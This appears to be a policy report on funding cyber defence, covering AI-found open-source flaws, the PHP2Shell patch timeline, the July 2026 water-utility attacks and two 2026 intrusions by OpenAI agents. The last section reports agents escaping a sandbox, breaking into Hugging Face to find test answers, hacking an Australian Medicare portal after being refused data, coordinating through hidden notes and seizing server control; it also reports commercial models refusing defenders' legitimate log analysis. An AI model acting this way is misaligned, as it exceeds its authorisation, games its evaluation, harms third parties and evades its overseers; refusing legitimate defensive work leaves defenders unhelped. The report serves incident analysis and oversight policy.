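Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). SoftwareReviews' *Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* describes a $100 million initiative. At least part of that is an in-kind contribution, since the partners receive use of a model.

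The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Outsiders cannot check the partners' total because Anthropic is withholding the details until users have installed the fixes.

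Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published figures for each stage of that work. These figures are more useful to a funder. The table covers only flaws that the model or a human reviewer rated high or critical severity.

| Stage | Flaws by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model flagged a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| Experts checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts agreed that it was real | 1,587 |
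| Experts agreed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Maintainers received a report | 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

Of the model's findings that were checked, nine in ten were real, but maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Some maintainers asked for reports before any expert had checked them, so the last two rows include flaws that skipped the earlier stages. Anthropic points out that maintainers usually get 90 days before the details become public, and that some fix flaws without announcing it. It also says that maintainers were overloaded, and that some asked it to send reports more slowly.

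Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws have patches and that Anthropic expects people to take its data on trust. The complaint about trust is fair, especially for the partners' 10,000 flaws. The complaint about patches is weaker, because the count came less than seven weeks after the launch. Still, Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is probably too optimistic, because it can include only flaws that someone has already patched and so leaves out the slowest ones. Anthropic's update does not give a cost per flaw, so its cost cannot be compared with DARPA's.

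### From discovery to an installed patch

After someone discovers a flaw, maintainers have to triage it, which means confirming it and judging how serious it is. Then they write and test a patch. Disclosure means telling the people who need to prepare, and eventually the public. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch.

PHP, an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of websites, shows how long this can take. In October 2026 its developers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider take control of a web server without a password. The table shows the timeline for the first flaw.

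| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the first signs of a problem to a working attack | 2024 to August 2026 | about two years |
| From the start of an AI-assisted audit to the first report | 30 July to 11 August 2026 | 12 days |
| From the report to confirmation | 11 to 15 August | 4 days |
| From confirmation to a patch | 15 August to 21 October | 67 days |
| From the patch to half of exposed services being safe | from 21 October | over 29 days |

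In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's upkeep, noticed that PHP could mishandle data when it ran out of memory. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) explains why nobody fixed it. The developers knew of no way to attack it, so they dealt with clearer problems first. Some possible fixes would have broken existing programs, and others might have made it easier to knock websites offline. The security team could not get everyone to agree on a fix. In a statement reported by ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the Foundation blamed a structural failure in its decision-making and resources.

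Calif, a security company, began auditing PHP in July 2026 at the Foundation's request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), Calif's researcher used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a way to exploit the problem in under two weeks, and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day. The researcher said he had used only models and tools that others could get, according to OKDiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026). If so, an attacker could have found the flaw too, and leaving it alone would not have kept anyone safe. The patch then became the team's top priority, but it took more than two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine.

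During those months, the developers had to decide whom to tell. Hosting companies and software distributors need time to prepare, but each one told might leak the secret. If each organisation independently has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all *n* of them do is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 organisations, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

The PHP flaws became known before the patch was released. Two days before the planned release, their identification numbers appeared online, and Calif published a video of its demonstration by mistake. The developers moved the release a day earlier, but the security company Chainguard published software containing the patch more than six hours before the new time. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records scanning by tools named after the flaws ten hours before the release. According to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), Amazon's decoy servers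 detected an attempted attack four days before the patch, and Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws.

OpenAI has since proposed a standard process for handling flaws that affect many products at once (Help Net Security, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, 2026). Maintainers would decide who to tell first, and each organisation would receive only the details it needs. This would limit what any one organisation could leak, though OpenAI accepts that even limited details can reveal a flaw.

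### Why installation took longest

Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP services. Operators updated 4.3 million on each of the two days after the release, but daily updates had fallen to about 346,000 by the following Monday, according to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*. About 24 million of the roughly 43 million services that revealed their version ran PHP 8.1 or older, which had no official fix. Only about 8.8 million vulnerable services could simply move to a fixed version. On 19 November more than half of the exposed services were still unpatched, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

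These counts are rough because more than half of PHP services hide their version, and some distributors patch old versions without changing the version number. Censys also counts services rather than machines, and one machine can run several. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives estimates ranging from only two million to more than five million exposed machines. The measured slowdown in patching is more reliable than the totals because Censys used the same method each day.

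Most owners of unpatched servers seem to have avoided break-ins so far, though some may not have noticed one yet. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks by mid-November but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was overblown because the attack is hard to carry out on a live system. Break-ins could still be serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attackers who got in through security equipment and used destructive tools on the servers behind it.

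### Whether AI speeds up the slow steps

AI both adds to the work of triage and reduces it. According to @IT, from July 2026 the PHP security team published 15 confirmed flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, or about seven for each flaw. The team uses AI to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision.

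Finding more flaws can lengthen the queue of unfixed ones. Suppose a project receives ten valid reports a month and can fix four, so its backlog grows by six a month. A grant that doubles the number of valid reports would make the backlog grow by 16 a month. A grant that lets the maintainers work twice as fast would cut the growth to two.

AI can patch software much faster when the code's owner can decide alone. The systems in DARPA's final took 45 minutes on average to write a patch. Anthropic says companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they did not have to wait for volunteers. PHP's developers also had advanced AI tools, but they needed a change that would not break other people's programs. AI can test such a change, but someone still has to decide which programs it is acceptable to break.

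There is little evidence that AI has sped up the installation of patches. In 2025 an ARPA-H official said that health care took 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Attackers, meanwhile, have become much faster. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that it used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate an attack and another month or two for criminals to get ready-made tools, but that it now takes hours or days.

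Daniel says that most companies test patches at length because they fear breaking something, and argues that they no longer have time. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing a failure that costs $1 million, and a successful attack would cost $50 million. Testing that removed all risk of failure would save $10,000 on average, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a successful attack by less than 1 in 5,000. But Daniel estimates that attackers exploit only 5% or 6% of known flaws, so companies need to rush only the urgent patches. Grants could pay for advice on which ones those are.

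OpenAI has suggested that AI might eventually scan the whole internet continuously and either warn the owners of vulnerable sites or patch the sites itself. This is still only an idea. It would deal directly with the slowest step, but a patch applied without the owner's knowledge could break a website that a business or hospital relies on.

### Why the market underfunds open-source software

Open-source software is a public good because one company's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, and people who don't pay can still use it. Suppose a repair costs *c* and is worth *b* to each of *N* users. Society gains from the repair if *Nb* > *c*, but a company acting alone will pay for it only if *b* > *c*. For example, a $100,000 repair worth $50 to each of 10,000 companies would bring $500,000 in benefits, but no company would pay for it alone.

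The PHP Foundation's only full-time employee is its executive director, and most of its 14 contractors work part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. PHP is still better off than many projects. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* notes that many open-source products depend on one volunteer or a small group.

### What grants would buy

The most direct grant pays for maintainers' time. Alpha-Omega, an industry-backed project that funds open-source security, is paying for a full-time engineer at the PHP Foundation for six months. PHP Foundation (2026) describes the engineer's job as an intermediary between the people who find flaws and the maintainers who must fix them. In the first month, the engineer concentrated on reproducing AI findings so that maintainers could judge them, according to PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem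 Security Engineering* (2026). A second person had joined by September. If such an engineer costs $200,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 50 for a year, more than three times the Foundation's staff.

In 2024, PHP's developers could not agree on how to fix the flaw, so more staff alone might not have fixed it. The Foundation now plans to allow majority votes and involve its leaders earlier in difficult problems. A funder could ask other projects to adopt a similar rule before paying for more engineers.

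Grants could also pay for repairs to old versions. The PHP developers made an exception and published code to fix three versions they no longer supported. Developer Ondřej Surý then produced installable packages for versions back to PHP 5.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Paying for this work in advance would help some of the 24 million services without an official release, but it might encourage owners to delay upgrading even longer.

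Rewriting software in a memory-safe language is meant to prevent flaws instead of finding them one by one. PHP's engine is written in C, which leaves programmers to manage the computer's memory themselves. Both October flaws involved memory mistakes, as did at least seven of the 18 flaws that PHP fixed on 19 November. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically, though not other kinds of flaw. But rewriting a large program is expensive and can introduce new errors, and a new PHP engine might break the add-ons that made the 2024 problem so hard to fix. Google has had good results in Android by using safer languages mainly for new code and leaving most old code in place. Grants for new components, or for rewriting small parts that handle untrusted data, would therefore make more sense than a grant to rewrite all of PHP.

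Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Researchers spent about 20 person-years on the proof for seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of C. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. AI may reduce the work required, but a proof still doesn't cover dangers that the specification leaves out.

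Small components that many products share are the best candidates for formal proofs. One is wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. A proof covering how the library checks a website's identity could have ruled out that kind of error.

### Whether large companies will pay anyway

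The calculation that explains underfunding also shows when a large company will pay for a repair. A cloud provider that stands to lose $10 million from a flaw will fund a $100,000 repair by itself, and other users will get it free. If most of the important software has at least one such user, philanthropists can leave much of this work to industry.

Recent spending gives this view some support. Glasswing's partners include some of the world's richest companies, and Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its cyber defence programme. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project also pairs maintainers with security engineers. According to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'*, the project has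 attracted even Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and has been a prominent critic of AI-generated reports.

However, much of this support consists of model access and help with finding flaws. The PHP Foundation says that AI finds flaws faster but cannot replace experienced engineers, and it has asked companies and governments for lasting funds. Large companies had good reasons to protect PHP between 2024 and 2026, but their money did not get the memory problem fixed. They also gain little from helping a small business replace software that went out of support four years ago. A philanthropist who pays for another AI scan of a major operating system may duplicate work that Google or Microsoft would do anyway. Companies are much less likely to pay someone to prepare patches for PHP 7.4, the most common version still in use.

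## Protecting water, power and hospitals from cyberattack

Small water utilities are a clear case of the poorly defended organisations that worry Murphy and Stone. A small town's water operator may have to drive to a pump station just to find out what equipment is there, while the owner of an old website can usually install a patch from the office. In July 2026 attackers disrupted water systems in several American states. OpenAI has since offered $1 billion, largely as access to its own models, to help utilities and other defenders with small budgets.

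### Why small water utilities are exposed

Water utilities run their machinery with equipment called operational technology, which is separate from the office computers they use for bills and email. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers, do much of this work, such as switching on a pump when the level in a tank drops. Pipes and pumps can be many miles apart, so utilities connected their controllers to the internet to let staff check on them remotely, but attackers can use the same connection. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from the federal government's audit office, reports that ageing control equipment is often incompatible with modern security protocols. Replacing it may cost more than a small utility can afford. Testing it is also risky, because a test that stops a pump can leave homes without water.

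Few small utilities have anyone whose main job is security. MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Philip Stupak, a former White House cyber official, as saying that these utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. Hinchman adds that security competes for money with the legal duty to keep water clean. A manager who can't afford both will probably spend on water treatment first.

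Federal law requires the least of the smallest water systems. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) and cover community water systems, which serve the same homes all year.

| People served by a system | Share of the 49,500 systems | Share of people served | Risk assessment and emergency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3,300 | 81% | 7% | Voluntary |
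| 3,301 to 9,999 | about 10% | about 9% | Compulsory |
| 10,000 or more | under 10% | 84% | Compulsory |

Utilities certify their own assessments, and many do the work badly or not at all. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements. In March 2023, EPA had told states to check the security of control equipment during routine inspections. Opponents sued, arguing that EPA had exceeded its powers, and EPA withdrew the instruction that October. According to Hinchman, EPA has since concluded that it has little authority to close the gaps for wastewater plants and small drinking-water systems.

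Some large water utilities are vulnerable too. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them. Those 97 serve about 26.6 million people, more than the roughly 23 million served by all 40,000 small systems combined. A government that wants to protect as many people as possible should start with those 97. Charities have more reason to fund small systems, because these are less able to pay for their own repairs.

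### The attacks of July 2026

Utilities had plenty of warning before they began to see suspicious activity on 26 July 2026. On 7 April, four federal agencies had described an urgent threat from hackers linked to Iran, who were disrupting control equipment at water plants (EPA, 2026). The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, updated its warning on 22 July, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (2026).

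The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) describes how the attackers found controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. They changed the controllers' network addresses, which cut them off from the utilities' computers, and set new passwords. Operators could no longer monitor some of their equipment and, in some cases, could not control it. At least one organisation also found changes to the programs on its controllers.

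In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700, an operator found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town used water stored in a tank until workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). Officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, told people to boil their water after a pump station failed, because a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes. Alpena Township, Michigan, lost remote monitoring but kept its water and sewers working, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). The FBI also received reports of flooding.

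The attackers hit more than 30 systems in Minnesota alone. Most kept operating manually, and utilities said water quality had not suffered, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. CISA later counted malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)). That figure includes systems that attackers targeted without interrupting water service. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, told PBS News soon after the attacks that very few cases had involved disruption.

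Several American officials said intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The FBI did not name a culprit in its alert, and a memo to water utilities obtained by Nextgov/FCW contained no direct evidence against Iran.

The unidentified July attackers did not need advanced tools. They broke in without exploiting a conventional software flaw, according to TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*, which reports research by the security company Securin. Between November 2023 and January 2024, other attackers compromised at least 75 controllers of a different make by exploiting default or missing passwords. In Muleshoe, Texas, attackers guessed the password for a control screen, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*.

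AI could still make the next attack worse. The July attackers mainly locked operators out. Causing lasting damage usually takes some knowledge of how a particular plant works, and a capable AI model might supply part of it. AI could also help a small group attack many more plants at once. Both dangers depend on attackers getting in, and many utilities have not closed the entry point the July attackers used. On 17 November, Securin could reach 791 units of one affected controller model over the internet, though some may belong to other industries.

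### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), announced on 3 September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access to the company's cyber models, training, technical support and partnerships. Water and electricity operators have priority, along with state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Of its two tiers, Daybreak Blue uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs. Users can ask the models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, rank weaknesses by severity, and write and test fixes.

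OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to Daybreak is mostly an in-kind contribution. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. The cost to OpenAI depends on what it spends to run the models, which may be much less than the price it charges. The announcement does not include a figure for training or technical support, which a utility with two technicians needs most.

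OpenAI wants recipients to use the money within six months, or by about early March 2027. If it divided the whole sum equally among the country's community water systems, each would get about $20,000, leaving nothing for power companies, banks or others. Many small utilities would struggle to use that much model access in six months. Large organisations with their own security teams could use it much faster, so the short deadline may favour the defenders who need the credits least. OpenAI could reduce this risk by reserving a share for small utilities and extending their deadline.

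OpenAI has not named the first recipients. It had already offered up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help to the states and utilities affected by the July attacks. OpenAI says teams used this help to check code and settings, write patches and confirm that the patches worked, all without interrupting the water supply, but it did not say how many utilities took part. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest in the new programme does not guarantee funding or a particular timeline.

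The most promising part for small utilities is a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns thousands of American public bodies about threats and helps them with incidents. The pilot gives a first group of water and public-sector defenders model access, guided training and hands-on help. They will learn to confirm findings, decide which matter most and organise repairs. OpenAI hopes the pilot will produce an approach that others can copy. It has not disclosed the size of the first group.

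The results OpenAI has published since then come from experts. According to its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. In a wider European review, which also used other companies' models, software maintainers assessed 88 potential problems and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's national response team found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik routers. MikroTik released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. No comparable figures exist yet for small American utilities.

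In the Polish case, a utility that owns one of these routers can benefit from the team's work by installing an update, without learning to use Daybreak. Credits might therefore do more for small utilities if they went to manufacturers of controllers and modems, or to agencies that test such equipment.

### A list of findings and nobody to act on it

Suppose a model finds 40 genuine problems at a small plant, and each takes half a day to check and repair. If the plant's technician can spare half a day a week, the job will take 40 weeks, so 14 problems will remain when the six months of free access end. A better model could at least help the technician choose which ones to fix first.

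The weakness behind the July attacks was also easy for a model to miss. About seven in ten of the exposed controllers were on mobile networks, according to research that TechRadar cites. Contractors had installed many of the modems, sometimes without documenting them. Daybreak can review a list of equipment, but it cannot add an unknown modem unless that modem appears in other data it has. Otherwise, someone has to find it by scanning the utility's internet addresses, going through its mobile phone bills or visiting the pump stations.

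A correctly identified flaw may still have no fix. TechRadar reports that this is true of 42% of the flaws Securin found in water equipment. In those cases the utility has to isolate or replace the equipment, which model credits don't pay for.

A model can still save a technician time. The FBI recommends comparing the program on each controller with a copy the utility trusts. This is slow by hand and may suit a model well. A model could also turn general federal advice into instructions for a particular firewall. Someone who understands the plant would still have to check those instructions, because a wrong setting could stop a pump. OpenAI says access is useful only to defenders with the training and support to use it.

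### Cheaper defences

The first repair is to take controllers off the public internet. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers attacked in July were connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between. A gateway makes remote staff identify themselves before they reach the controller, and would have blocked the simplest version of the attack. Utilities can also segment their networks, dividing them so that someone who breaks into the billing computer cannot reach the pumps. Neither measure is complete protection, and even a careful utility may overlook a modem. The attackers targeted utilities of all sizes, including some with mature security programmes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026).

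Manual fallback has the best evidence from real attacks. It kept the water flowing in Braham and most of the other Minnesota towns, and the FBI lists the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each victim was affected. In the earlier model of discovery and repair, it raises the repair rate without making a break-in less likely. It also helps when equipment fails for ordinary reasons.

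Stored water gives operators time to switch to manual operation. If 1,700 people each use 100 gallons a day, a full 100,000-gallon tank lasts about 14 hours. Staffing limits how long manual operation can continue. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, which is more than four workers can cover at five shifts each. A utility with three technical employees could manage for a few days but not for a month, unless neighbouring towns lent it staff. Utilities should agree on staff sharing and practise it before an attack.

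Backups are cheap as well. A utility that keeps a trusted offline copy of each controller's program can reload it after an attack instead of paying an engineer to rewrite it. The FBI advises checking the copy first, because a backup made after the break-in may contain the attacker's changes.

Most of these jobs need a skilled person for only a few days a year, so it makes sense for utilities to share one. If a specialist costs $150,000 a year and divides 2,000 hours equally among 20 utilities, each utility gets 100 hours for $7,500. Covering all 40,000 small systems would take 2,000 specialists and $300 million a year, and finding that many skilled people might be harder than finding the money. Texas is trying a related approach through university-based security centres, which help organisations that lack expertise and give students practical experience. A separate project there, which began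 in August 2026, offers water utilities free assessments and help with repairs.

Sharing a specialist works particularly well where one contractor has made the same mistake in many places. The FBI noticed that outside companies had set up similar networks for several victims, so an attacker who succeeded once could repeat the method. A specialist who works out how to fix one of these networks can repeat the repair just as easily. However, an attacker who stole the specialist's access could reach all 20 water systems.

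Volunteer programmes cost even less. DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of a hacker conference, matches security experts with small water utilities. The volunteers can change default passwords and list equipment, but a utility cannot count on them in the middle of the night, and there is little evidence on how many weaknesses such programmes remove. Volunteers are probably best used for a first check, with paid staff doing the follow-up work.

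### Who should pay

The case for outside money is weaker for water than for open-source software, where a fix to a project like PHP helps millions of strangers. Water systems generally do not connect to one another, so a safer pump in Braham mainly benefits the people who pay Braham's water bills.

How much security people can afford depends on the size of the system that serves them. The average small system serves about 570 people, so contributing $7,500 a year toward a shared specialist would cost each of them around $13. In a city of 55,000, it would cost 14 cents per person. Large utilities should pay for their own security, and regulators should make sure they do. Many small utilities could afford a shared specialist but not new control equipment as well.

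Governments have a further reason to pay if the attacker is a foreign state. Braham's mayor told NPR that the attackers were looking for vulnerable technology, not targeting his town. A town of 1,700 cannot deter Iran, and the United States doesn't expect it to pay for its own air defences. Congress has authorised several technical help and grant programmes for water security, but it has not specified funding for two of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The administration has proposed cuts to CISA programmes that help utilities.

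The American Water Works Association supports national minimum security requirements, written with help from water professionals (AWWA, 2026). Several water associations want an independent body to set the requirements, with EPA overseeing it. Binding rules would probably do more than voluntary advice for the 97 large utilities with serious weaknesses. A new rule without funding might only add paperwork for a utility with one technician.

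Manufacturers and contractors could prevent some of these problems at little cost. A controller that will not run until its owner changes the default password protects every customer who buys it. Security companies are also giving some services away. Accenture (2026) announced that, with Dragos and the SANS Institute, it would provide about $10 million in funding and services for up to 500 water, electricity and gas utilities, an average of $20,000 each if all 500 take part. Unlike model credits, the package includes hardware and people to install it, but it will reach fewer than 1% of the more than 50,000 utilities small enough to qualify. Companies also use these offers to find customers, so utilities should ask what the services will cost when the free period ends, and what Daybreak will cost after March.

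Philanthropy is most useful for paying the people who make free tools usable. At the price assumed above, $10 million would pay for about 67 shared specialists, who could serve some 1,300 small utilities for a year. A funder with enough money for half the counties in a state could test this inexpensively by choosing the counties by lottery. Internet scans before and after would show whether exposed controllers disappeared faster in the chosen counties, without relying on the utilities' own reports. Scans cannot measure manual fallback, so the funder would also need to time some drills. Governments and ratepayers should fund the 2,000 or so specialists needed for the whole country.

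### Power grids and hospitals

An attack on the power grid can spread much further than an attack on a water plant, because local networks connect to a transmission system that crosses state lines. The grid is also more strictly regulated. An industry body writes cybersecurity standards for the interconnected network, and a federal commission oversees them. Hammer notes that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid. In Ukraine, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in 2015, and crews restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. Philanthropic money would add little for large transmission companies, but small local electricity suppliers have much the same staffing problems as small water utilities.

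Hospitals are harder to run manually. Nurses can write notes on paper, but they lose automatic drug-allergy warnings and the ability to send scans to specialists elsewhere. In 2017 the WannaCry attack led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, although a patch for the flaw had been available for about two months. Hospitals therefore need tested backups and a quick way to restore the most important systems first. They should also arrange an emergency water supply because, as Hinchman points out, patient care depends on water.

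## Responding to AI incidents: the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

A water utility that loses its controllers can pump by hand without knowing who attacked it, but stopping the attacker may need help from whoever runs the attacking system. This problem arose in 2026 in two break-ins by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was running the agents in both cases and had not intended them to break into anything.

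### Nine days and 83 days

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards and ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out through a flaw in the sandbox's software supply. They inferred that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, might hold answers to their test problems, and broke in using login credentials left exposed online and flaws in the site's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

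The Medicare case was smaller. In June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied it some information. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. The agent read internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no sign that it reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Information Age).

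| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the Australian government |
| Public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July | 24 September |
| Victim starts repairs | by 16 July | by 14 September |
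| OpenAI stops the system | test halted 20 July, all use of the research model 25 July | no date published |
| Outside review | 26 August | recommendations on 10 November, findings unpublished |

OpenAI warned Hugging Face nine days after its break-in began, and the Australian government 83 days after the Medicare intrusion began. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare incident and another 29 to send a warning. It attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In July, it had warned Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but that case was easier to confirm because Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion and could compare evidence.

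### The victim's logs and the developer's

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system that sorts the company's security records spotted the attack. Staff also used AI to go through over 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials without knowing whose model had carried out the attack.

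The staff first tried commercial models for this analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

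Identifying who was responsible required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while investigating an alarm on its own network, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

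The Australian government's systems missed the Medicare intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion by searching billions of past test and training runs, in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had been less watchful, Australia might have learned of the intrusion even later.

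Only the developer can keep a full record of what its agents did and why. But organisations that might be attacked can keep and monitor their own logs, and governments or charities can help pay for that.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

OpenAI emailed its Medicare warning at 2:42 a.m. to a public address for reporting security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice it for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The company and the government therefore had contact at a senior level, but no agreed way to use it for an incident.

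The delay mattered because the flaw stayed open. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner didn't, and someone else could have found it too. An early warning, even with incomplete facts, would have let the agency take the portal offline while both sides checked. Some early warnings will be wrong, but closing a statistics website for a few days does little harm.

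Fixing the government's side would cost little, because Services Australia already had a security centre that worked around the clock and only needed to send the mailbox's messages there. In 2024 the national auditor, ANAO, had already found the agency's procedures only "partly effective" and said it was not well placed to keep services running after a major attack, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). ANAO also noted that 82% of the central government bodies that assessed themselves said they had an incident response plan, though such a plan can still omit the mailbox.

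News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Passing the email on immediately would have saved nine days, and sending it on 12 August would have saved 29. Monitoring that caught the agent at the portal could have saved nearly all 92. Funding only faster handling of developers' warnings would have produced the smallest of these improvements.

### Authority to stop a running system

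Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI had several chances to do so before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving notes for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call linked it to the cyber tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

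Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alarm worked, but the people who responded to it let the tests continue, so more alarms would not have been enough. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand what the agents' messages to one another meant.

OpenAI has since changed the rule. Staff who receive a severe alert can end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. An outside auditor could test the new rule by staging an alarm at night and timing the response, but only if OpenAI agreed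 or a law required it.

Stopping a model also requires knowing where every copy is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version.

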